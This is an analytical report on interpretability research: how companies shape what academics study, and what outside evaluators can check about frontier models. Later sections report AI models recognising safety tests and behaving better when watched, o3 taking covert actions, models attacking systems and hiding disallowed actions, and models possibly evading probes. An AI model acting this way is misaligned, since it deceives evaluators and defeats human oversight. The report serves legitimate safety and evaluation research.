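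Peer review would not remove all of these problems. In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. Reviewers also miss faults that a whole field shares, such as the lack of proper baselines that Saphra and Wiegreffe note in many early probing studies. Ghosh argues that the choice between a journal and a blog matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work. Anthropic released the code for the J-lens but not Claude itself, so by that standard it did well on the method and much less well on its claims about Claude.

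## Does industry change what the field studies, or would it have gone this way anyway?

After Anthropic published the J-lens in July 2026, researchers elsewhere tested it on open-weight models. In October, Anthropic announced an improved version, the J++ lens, with a correction from a LessWrong post. None of this work would exist in its present form without the J-lens paper. But some of the same people might have spent the year on a similar tool anyway, in which case Anthropic changed the details of their research more than its subject.

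### What would count as influence

Companies' influence on an interpretability topic is the share of the field's papers on that topic today minus what the share would have been if companies had stayed out of interpretability. Nobody can observe the second share. If 30% of papers now used sparse autoencoders and 25% would have done so anyway, the influence would be five percentage points, even if companies had written half of the sparse autoencoder papers. A company might also bring a topic forward by a year, in which case its influence would be large that year and then fade to nothing.

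Companies and universities could come to share an agenda in at least five ways, and each should leave a different pattern of evidence.

| Explanation | How the agenda comes to be shared | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Companies tell employees what to work on | People change topic soon after joining, and again when the company's priorities change |
| Hiring | Companies recruit people who already study their topics | People studied the topic before they moved and keep studying it afterwards |
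| Dependence | Outsiders use models and tools that companies release | Outside work starts after a release, concentrates on the released models, and continues after the company loses interest |
| Imitation | Outsiders copy prestigious work | A burst of outside papers follows a famous result, even if no new tool came with it |
| Common cause | The same worries, discoveries or donors move both groups | Both groups start at about the same time, including outsiders with no company ties |

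Companies can change what the field studies through assignment, dependence and imitation. If a common cause explains the shift, the field would have moved the same way without them. Hiring is harder to classify. If a company recruits someone who would have studied circuits at a university anyway, the hire doesn't add a researcher to the topic. But students may choose circuits because they hope a company will hire them. The company would then have influenced them before they applied, but their records would look the same as those of people who were already interested.

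### Who started using sparse autoencoders?

Sparse autoencoders are a good test case because the dates are known and the method's reputation has both risen and fallen. The underlying idea, sparse coding, comes from neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed it in the 1990s to explain how the visual cortex might represent images. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues at Princeton published a paper in 2018 that applied it to the meanings of words. In 2021, Olshausen and Yann LeCun, who then worked at both Facebook and New York University, co-wrote a paper that applied it to Transformers. None of these papers started a wave of interpretability research.

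Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave researchers a stronger reason to try separating a model's features. It examined small networks that stored more features than they had neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, would explain why single neurons seem to have several meanings. If large models do the same, researchers need a way to pull the features apart, and the paper discussed sparse coding as one option. That December, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, reported early trials of sparse autoencoders on artificial data.

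Two fuller papers appeared 19 days apart in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and three co-authors from outside the large companies posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September. It used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. On 4 October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which examined a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Both projects used very small models, so neither depended on access to a frontier system.

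The two papers appeared too close together for either team to have copied the other's finished work, though the teams moved in overlapping circles and may have known of each other's plans. A company assigning its researchers to the topic can't explain why outsiders published first. A common cause fits better, since both teams were trying to solve superposition and came from communities worried about advanced AI. Given these dates, researchers would almost certainly have applied the method to language models by the end of 2023 even without Anthropic's October paper.

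Although outsiders published the first solution, companies may still have influenced the field earlier by persuading it that the problem mattered. Anthropic had done a lot to define the problem in 2022, and OpenAI's *Zoom In* had drawn attention to neurons with several meanings two years before that. Cunningham later joined Anthropic, which fits the explanation that companies hire people who already share their interests, because Cunningham's interest clearly came before the job.

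### The follow-up work

Companies were more important in what happened next. In April 2024, Google DeepMind published a progress update that it said was inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates. It listed its interpretability team's two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In June, OpenAI described an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Within nine months of *Towards Monosemanticity*, all three companies had published on sparse autoencoders.

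Much of this research tried to improve the trade-off between reproducing the activations x accurately and using few features. The usual method minimised

‖x − (f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ)‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ),

where the f's are feature strengths, the d's are directions of length 1, and λ sets the penalty for using features. The penalty also distorts the strengths. If only one feature is present and its true strength is a, training minimises (a − f)² + λf. The best value of f is a − λ/2, which is always too low.

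*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 conference paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and six others, all at Google DeepMind, addressed this problem. It used one part of the network to select features and another to estimate their strength, and applied the penalty only to the selection. The resulting autoencoders needed about half as many active features to reproduce the activations equally well.

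University researchers took up the method too. Samuel Marks, then at Northeastern University, led a 2024 project that connected autoencoder features into circuits and used them to remove a bias from a classifier. The burst of papers after Anthropic's results is consistent with researchers imitating industry work, and the later use of Gemma Scope with their depending on it. Neither shows how many of these researchers would have developed the September paper's method on their own.

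Google DeepMind's team later regretted how it had spent the year. In its December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress on the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. A lower error score didn't show what the autoencoder could be used for. The team had hoped for an interpretable representation of any activation, but six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether that was possible.

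### When the method failed practical tests

By early 2025, several groups were testing whether sparse autoencoders helped with tasks that mattered for other reasons. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported one such test, on detecting users' harmful intent. They chose this task partly because they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage. They thought a probe limited to a few understandable features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so should do better on unfamiliar prompts.

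The probes were trained on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, using the assistant version of Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safeguards. Others put a harmful-sounding request inside a harmless one, such as a question about how many words the request contained. Another 3,850 prompts came from different data sets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

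| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar prompts |
| Probe using one autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
| Probe using about 20 features | Worked on familiar kinds of prompt, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| About 20 features, after further autoencoder training on chats | Closed about half the gap with the ordinary probe |
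| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder | Significantly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts |

The last row suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information the probe needed. Smith and colleagues suggest that the results may also have been poor because the model has no single concept of harmful intent for a feature to capture. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped the team find and remove accidental clues in the data, such as prompts ending in brackets, that the ordinary probe might otherwise have learned.

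One failure on one model would not have been enough to change the team's plans. The team also cited three parallel projects outside the company. One of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted inputs. Averaged across data sets, probes built on autoencoders did worse than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, in all four conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues noted "surprisingly few negative results" on practical tasks, while the promising results they reviewed each examined a single example. That imbalance is worrying given how many autoencoders the field had trained.

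Two of the three outside projects were less independent than they look, because they shared authors with Google DeepMind's report. Kantamneni and Engels worked in Neel Nanda's MATS stream, according to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the first paper with them. Arthur Conmy, who also worked on the report, co-wrote the second, a study of removing knowledge from models. The third came from Stanford, where Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found in January 2025 that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at controlling a model's output and detecting concepts.

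The Stanford result is important evidence that universities don't simply follow when companies change direction. The Stanford team published its broad negative result about two months before Google DeepMind announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. But the team used Gemma models and autoencoders released by Google, so its criticism depended on a company's tools.

### Did universities follow the change?

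If outsiders had simply copied Google DeepMind, research with sparse autoencoders should have declined after March 2025. Nobody seems to have published a count of such papers, but *HalluSAE* and others were still using or training autoencoders in 2026. Publication delay may explain some of these papers, since a project that began in early 2025 could reach a conference in 2026.

Researchers outside the companies also had reasons to keep using sparse autoencoders. Free autoencoders reduce the resources needed for another project, as the dependence explanation predicts, and Google DeepMind itself still considers them powerful for discovering things researchers weren't looking for. Not every company had turned away from the method, and in June 2026 Anthropic published work by its fellows on a new version, turn-averaged sparse autoencoders. A university group that kept using the method could therefore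 have been ignoring one company, following another, or deciding for itself.

Some academics drew a different conclusion from the failures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) start with a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

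They propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. They also want researchers to ask whether the data could single out one explanation, because several may fit equally well. In a statement of its new direction published the same month, Google DeepMind also warned researchers against fooling themselves, but its remedy was to test ideas on practical tasks. The two groups saw similar weaknesses and reacted differently, which is some evidence that companies don't decide how academics respond.

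### What the companies want now

Google DeepMind calls its new approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start from a larger goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and measure progress on a task they can study today. They try simple methods first and develop complex ones only if the simple ones fail. The team allows open-ended exploration but aims to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that can check the results.

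The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In safety tests before release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it often recognised that it was in a test. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Researchers can derive such a direction, called a steering vector, from a single pair of contrasting prompts. This one worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which researchers had put a lot of work into developing.

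The argument for the new approach depends on beliefs that many university researchers don't share. Google DeepMind's priority is ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, goes well, and it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It concedes that some of its advice is less relevant to people who mainly want to understand networks. It also credits academics and the safety community with helping it reach these conclusions, and calls on university researchers to join it. If many do, it will be hard to tell whether they are imitating the company or agree with an argument that academics helped to make.

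Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing how models process information at different levels of detail. The team still does some basic science, but now gives higher priority to detecting misaligned behaviour that isn't described in a model's output and to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

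Lindsey's reasons come largely from problems at the companies. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Interpretability is well suited to that question, and the company has an urgent reason to answer it.

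These changes in priorities are good evidence that a company can redirect its own employees, though Lindsey's team may also have agreed with every reason given for them. They are not yet evidence about universities. Lindsey's update is two days old, and researchers who turn to similar questions in 2027 might be responding to the same public incidents rather than to Anthropic's priorities.

Research at a third company, Goodfire, is moving in a different direction. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who now works there, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders partly because it misread its early evidence. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which described information about cars apparently hidden among a network's neurons for dogs. He now says that no later neurons read the combination as a car, so nothing was hidden there. This circuit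 was also the only one of its kind that the team published, and the only one he ever saw.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model from that research, with ordinary design improvements but the same size and data. The original had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but he rates 99–100% of those in the improved model as easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) had one main function and about 7% had two related ones. Researchers were much less optimistic in 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity* gave its median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability and a project at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

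Cammarata acknowledges that those percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for a single job, and he calls the whole account a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers further support, but it also comes from Goodfire, and Cammarata is a coauthor. If he is right, an example from OpenAI helped send much of the field in a less useful direction for several years. University researchers could have made the same mistake, but it might have spread more slowly from a less famous group.

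The companies have different agendas, so universities have no single one to copy. Google DeepMind favours simple methods that solve practical problems, Anthropic is moving towards monitoring and investigations while its fellows still improve autoencoders, and Goodfire wants to return to neurons. Any measure that groups all company research together would hide these differences.

### What happens to the people?

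Individual careers suggest that companies hire people who already work on these topics more than they assign the topics to researchers after hiring them. By May 2026, Subhash Kantamneni was at Anthropic, where he was one of three lead authors of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. If the second copy can rebuild it accurately, the description must have carried much of the information. Samuel Marks, another author, had previously worked on autoencoder features at Northeastern.

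Kantamneni moved from testing one way of making activations readable to inventing another. Readers could see this as the same research question or as a change of method that came with a new job. The company's resources mattered either way, since the team applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

Other authors also worked on interpretability before they joined company projects. Josh Engels, who led the critical study with Kantamneni, and Bilal Chughtai, whom Sharkey and colleagues listed at Apollo Research in early 2025, both signed Google DeepMind's statement that December. Kola Ayonrinde, who had helped write a strict definition of mechanistic interpretability, led the J++ lens project as an Anthropic Fellow. But these are people with prominent papers, so their careers can't show what happened to researchers who left interpretability when they changed jobs.

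Hiring can still affect a field this small, even if it doesn't change anyone's interests. Anthropic described mechanistic interpretability as "a small field, although growing quite quickly" when it advertised jobs in April 2024. A few recruits can take much of the expertise on a particular method with them. They may study the same question with better equipment, while the university they left may have nobody to teach the method.

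### Methods that came from universities

Probing, an older method from universities, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that companies set the field's direction. Google DeepMind found it "really good and cheap" at detecting harmful intent, and better than the method that company researchers had helped make popular. But the company also changed probing's purpose from studying grammar to watching for dangerous requests, so companies may influence which questions people ask with a method even when they did not invent it.

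Activation patching has a more mixed origin, in both industry and academia. One early version came from a 2020 paper on gender bias. Its first author, Jesse Vig, worked at Salesforce, and most of his co-authors were at universities. Another came from a Stanford-led project on how models reason about word meanings. Neither Salesforce nor Stanford was building the leading language models, so the technique didn't depend on a frontier company.

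The same thing is still happening with newer tools. The original J-lens averages over many positions in a text and weights them equally, although some are very noisy. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and learns to give the unhelpful groups little weight. The correction it takes from LessWrong relies on layerwise relevance propagation, a way of tracing an output back through a network. Anthropic's tool therefore now includes a technique that researchers in Berlin and elsewhere published in 2015, before the company was founded.

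These examples show that companies often adopt outside ideas, but companies may still influence what the field studies. When a frontier company adopts a method, its choice can determine which version becomes well known. Sparse coding had been available for more than 25 years before *Towards Monosemanticity*, but only a few groups had used it on language models.

### Donors behind both groups

Philanthropy could explain part of the shared agenda, because some of the same people have funded both Anthropic and research outside it. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt were among the named investors in Anthropic's first funding round, a $124 million round announced in May 2021. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which has funded interpretability research and MATS. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, for which Apollo Research compiled the 2025 review of open problems.

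The donors' interest also began before the current companies' research programmes. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, three years before *Zoom In*. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to award about $40 million across 21 areas, some of which involved model internals. These sums cover much more than interpretability, so they can't be used to estimate how many interpretability researchers depend on philanthropy.

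People also move between the funders and the companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining the charity full-time in 2019 to investigate the potential effects of powerful AI, and leaving to help design Claude's character. The new job is not in interpretability, but the move shows that a funder and a company can hire people with the same concerns.

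If donors were the main cause, groups that received their money would choose topics similar to the companies' even without company mentors, tools or staff, and academics with neither donor money nor company ties would choose different ones. The September 2023 autoencoder paper partly fits this prediction, since its authors came from the safety community outside the large companies. Later work is weaker evidence, because donors also pay for programmes in which company researchers supervise the projects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* came out of a programme that Open Philanthropy has supported, had a Google DeepMind mentor, and included Max Tegmark of MIT among its authors. The finished paper doesn't show which of these connections determined its subject.

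Companies can influence which methods researchers study even when donors fund the work. For example, a foundation might support research on sparse autoencoders because its staff were impressed by Anthropic's results.

### Who chooses the subject of a meeting?

Companies also organise discussions about the field's future. In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic invited academic and industry researchers to a meeting called "Interpretability: the next 5 years" and asked them to contribute short papers. Organisers can influence such a meeting by choosing whom to invite and what to ask, even without telling anyone what to conclude.

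The organisers also invited someone who disagreed with them. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), a Stanford professor who co-wrote the critical study led by Wu, recommends that the field develop deeper theory, study things people care about, make more practical improvements to models, and "diversify away from AI safety". He argues that gains in safety have come mostly from testing models' behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. When GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, OpenAI noticed it in the model's behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, no analysis of the model's internals helped to fix it.

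The example has lost some force since then, because Anthropic has used steering vectors and natural language autoencoders to find signs that Claude recognised tests, which its behaviour alone had not shown. But Potts also argued more broadly that interpretability should serve linguistics, cognitive science and better models as well as safety. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the two best-known company teams, have since moved further towards safety, contrary to his advice.

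A single contribution isn't enough to tell what the meeting changed. That would require the guest list, the organisers' questions, and the participants' research from before and after the meeting. Following people who were invited but couldn't attend would also help, because they were presumably as interested as those who attended.

### Evidence from AI as a whole

The best-known study of whether companies narrow research covers AI in general and is now mainly of historical interest. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI preprints and found that their diversity had stopped growing in the years before the study. They also found that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential, measured partly by citations. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing, and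 did less work on other methods, on ethics and society, and on applications such as health.

One way to measure diversity, which the study used, takes into account how different the subjects are. If pᵢ is the share of work on subject i and dᵢⱼ is the distance between subjects i and j, then

diversity = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ,

summed over all pairs of different subjects. Suppose half of a field's papers use sparse autoencoders and half use probes. Counting each pair once, the diversity is 0.25 if the two methods are as different as possible (a distance of 1), but only 0.05 if their distance is 0.2. A study of interpretability would therefore have to decide how different two ways of reading the same activations are, and the answer could determine whether the field seems narrow.

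The result is compatible with industry shaping the research agenda but doesn't establish it. Companies may specialise in a few profitable subjects while universities cover the rest, in which case company research would be narrower but the field as a whole would not. Deep learning also worked extremely well, which gave academics a reason to adopt it whatever companies did. The study was finished before sparse autoencoders became popular, so it doesn't cover their rise. The later Census-linked study followed individuals but didn't track what they researched.

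### Data that could settle it

The most useful data set would follow the same interpretability researchers for several years before and after they joined a company. It would include blog posts as well as papers, and label the question, the method and the model studied separately. A switch from sparse autoencoders to probes on the same question should not count as a new research agenda. Labelers should not know where the author worked at the time.

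Researchers could compare people who moved to industry with similar people who stayed in universities. Suppose the share of safety questions in the movers' papers rises from 20% to 50% after the move, while the share in the stayers' papers rises from 20% to 35% over the same years. The general trend accounts for 15 points of the movers' 30-point rise, which leaves 15 that might be due to the move. That estimate would be too high if people moved because their interests had already begun to change, so researchers should also check that the two groups' topics followed similar trends for several years before the move.

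The field may be too small for precise answers. A simple comparison needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level. It would be difficult to find 80 interpretability researchers who moved from universities to companies and published enough work both before and after the move.

Tool releases offer another test. Qwen Scope provides autoencoders for only some Qwen models, so someone could compare how often outsiders studied the supported and unsupported models before and after its release. A rise only for the supported models would be good evidence that outside research depends on such tools. The study would also have to check what those researchers had worked on before, to tell whether the tools attracted them to sparse autoencoders or only to a different Qwen model.

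Separating the influence of companies from that of donors requires funding data. The acknowledgments in papers, which name funders, are a good start, but rejected grant applications would be more useful because they record what researchers wanted to study before anyone paid them. Foundations and companies have those applications and the lists of projects that fellows chose from, but they rarely publish them.

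## Can outsiders check what companies say about their most capable models?

When Anthropic reports that Claude recognised a safety test without saying so, the evidence consists of activations that only Anthropic holds. Outsiders can accept the claim, ask for more access, or test the model through a chat window, although its behaviour there may not bear on the claim. A few organisations now have more access than the public. They use it mostly to assess the risks of advanced AI, and few of their published evaluations involve interpretability.

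### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early case for giving evaluators more than inputs and outputs in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading closed models relied on black-box access and a few documents. The paper distinguishes five kinds of access.

| Access | What an evaluator can use | What an evaluator can confirm |
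|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | How the model behaves on the inputs tried |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to a different output |
| De facto white-box | Any experiment on the internals, run indirectly so that nobody can copy the weights | Whether activations carry a piece of information, and what happens when someone changes them |
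| White-box | The weights and activations themselves, with permission to train the model further | The same, without relying on the company's servers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Whether the company's methods and choice of results support its claim |

According to Casper and colleagues, an evaluator with de facto white-box access can run the same tests as one with full white-box access, and loses only the ability to copy the weights. A company could therefore let outsiders check a claim about a model's internals without handing over the model.

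Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators can't check a model adequately from its inputs and outputs alone. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so evaluators have to guess which ones will expose a fault. They also can't test the model separately from the filters a company puts around it. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, lets evaluators search for harmful inputs systematically, and further training can show whether a model has dangerous abilities that it normally doesn't display.

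*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum needed for an audit. Such access gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible because different claims need different evidence. If a company claims that its chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent, the natural check is to ask the chatbot repeatedly, in different ways. Someone with only the weights would learn less about the product, which also includes the filters. But questioning the chatbot can't confirm a claim about its activations.

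While lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google may have been right about source code, since the code that trains a model doesn't show what the model learned, but that doesn't justify withholding weights and activations.

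Evaluators also need information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines model access, information and time into access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. An evaluator with only a few days can run existing tests but has little time to design a new one, find its mistakes and run it again. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

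### One claim, part by part

Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview are a good worked example because the company measured the same thing in the model's words and its activations. Anthropic restricted this model to selected organisations in April 2026, so most outsiders lacked even black-box access.

According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It found that the model showed awareness in its written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, and unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Anthropic found the unspoken cases with probes built from contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that puts activations into words. When the company suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

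| Part of the claim | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| The model rarely wrote that it might be in a test | Anthropic's prompts and the model's raw written reasoning |
| Its activations indicated awareness more often | The same prompts, plus the activations |
| The probes detected awareness and not something similar | Activations for prompts the outsider chooses |
| Awareness changed how the model behaved | Permission to alter activations and run the model again |
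| The published figures are representative | Records of the probes, prompts and model versions that Anthropic tried |

With black-box access, an outsider could check only how often the model mentioned a test, and only if the company shared the raw reasoning. Even that would take many runs, because at a rate of 0.8%, 1,000 runs would produce about 8 mentions, and the count could easily be 3 or 14 by chance. Grey-box access to next-word probabilities would add little, though it might show how often the model came close to mentioning a test.

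De facto white-box access would let an outsider train a new probe, compare it with Anthropic's, and repeat the suppression experiment. But the outsider would still need the company's own records to find out whether Anthropic had tried 20 probes and reported the most striking one.

The 6.5% also depends on how often the probes make mistakes. Suppose a probe correctly flags a fraction s of the cases in which the model is aware of a test, and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others. If the model is aware in a fraction p of all cases, the measured rate is

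r = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (r − f) / (s − f).

If r is 6.5% and s is 80%, the true rate depends on f, the share of other cases that the probe wrongly flags. The true rate is about 7% if f is 1%, and 2% if f is 5%. If f is 6.5%, every flag could be a mistake. To estimate f, an outsider would need cases in which the model almost certainly does not suspect a test, such as ordinary conversations with customers. The company has these, but privacy may prevent it from sharing them.

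### When a model recognises the test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance to do otherwise. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being watched is weak evidence of what it would do unobserved.

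In the worst case, tests could miss nearly all of a model's misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 96% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of runs, or one in 500. UK AISI's finding doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or behave the same way whatever it concludes.

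Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how awareness of being evaluated affects the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 by editing the model's written reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it was in an evaluation, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. But o3 still acted covertly in many runs where its reasoning mentioned an evaluation.

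That experiment works only if a model writes down its suspicions. In Mythos Preview, most of the awareness that Anthropic detected was unspoken. Apollo Research also cites a later Anthropic analysis that used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences. Those sentences showed signs of awareness 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned being aware. The 0.8%, 6.5%, 16% and 96% figures come from different models, tests and definitions, so they don't form a trend.

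UK AISI has followed related changes for longer. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government, charities and universities to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on the institute's own tests of models before release. It found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The second report is stronger evidence because it measures models instead of collecting forecasts, although the same institute produced both.

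Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should get the same access as a company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. Anthropic has suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to see how they behave without it. If outsiders can't do the same, they are testing a model that may treat the situation as a test, while the company is testing one that treats it as real. This is a good argument, but Apollo Research would benefit if companies accepted it, because it tests models for all the frontier companies and would be among the first to get the access.

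Activations have limits too. Apollo Research argues that training is less likely to suppress them than to change a model's words. This is plausible, but training could still suppress them. If a company trained a model until probes stopped detecting awareness, the model might learn to evade the probes and remain aware. Suppressing awareness can also change a model in other ways, as Neel Nanda warned about Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Outsiders would want to run the experiment themselves partly to look for such side effects.

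### What evaluators get now

In January 2026, two years after Casper and colleagues' paper, Charnock and colleagues found that companies still often gave outside evaluators only black-box access, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has since worked inside two companies. The table lists examples from Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and METR's list of its work.

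| Evaluator and subject | What the evaluator had |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research and UK AISI: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week each with the model |
| Apollo Research, jointly with OpenAI: o3 | The ability to edit the model's written reasoning |
| METR: Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, March 2026 | Three weeks for one person to attack part of the system |
| METR: Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | A programming interface and a little company information |
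| METR: misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report |
| METR and Redwood Research: OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, October 2026 | Three weeks for two people to attack the system |
| METR: AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data |

None of these arrangements clearly gave an outside body unrestricted access to a closed frontier model's activations. The o3 project came closest, but it involved the model's written reasoning, not its internals. For the most part, evaluators are still asking for white-box access to closed frontier models.

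Access to the systems around a model can be valuable even without interpretability. METR's staff found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and, with Redwood Research, a number in OpenAI's. This work tested whether the companies could catch a misbehaving model, which the researchers could not have done with only chat access to the model.

Black-box testing is also running short of hard problems. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Mythos 5 and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on trends in earlier models and on what Anthropic told it.

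Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

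The phrase "employee-like" leaves unclear whether the six can run experiments on Claude's activations, since many employees at a large company never handle a model's weights. For interpretability claims, it would be more useful to know whether METR can use the same tools as Jack Lindsey's team.

### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It bases this on claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. It also claims that safeguards would catch or limit harm if those judgements were wrong. The limitations it lists include that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

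In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

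Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic claimed, but their reasons differed from the company's. They mainly cited the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

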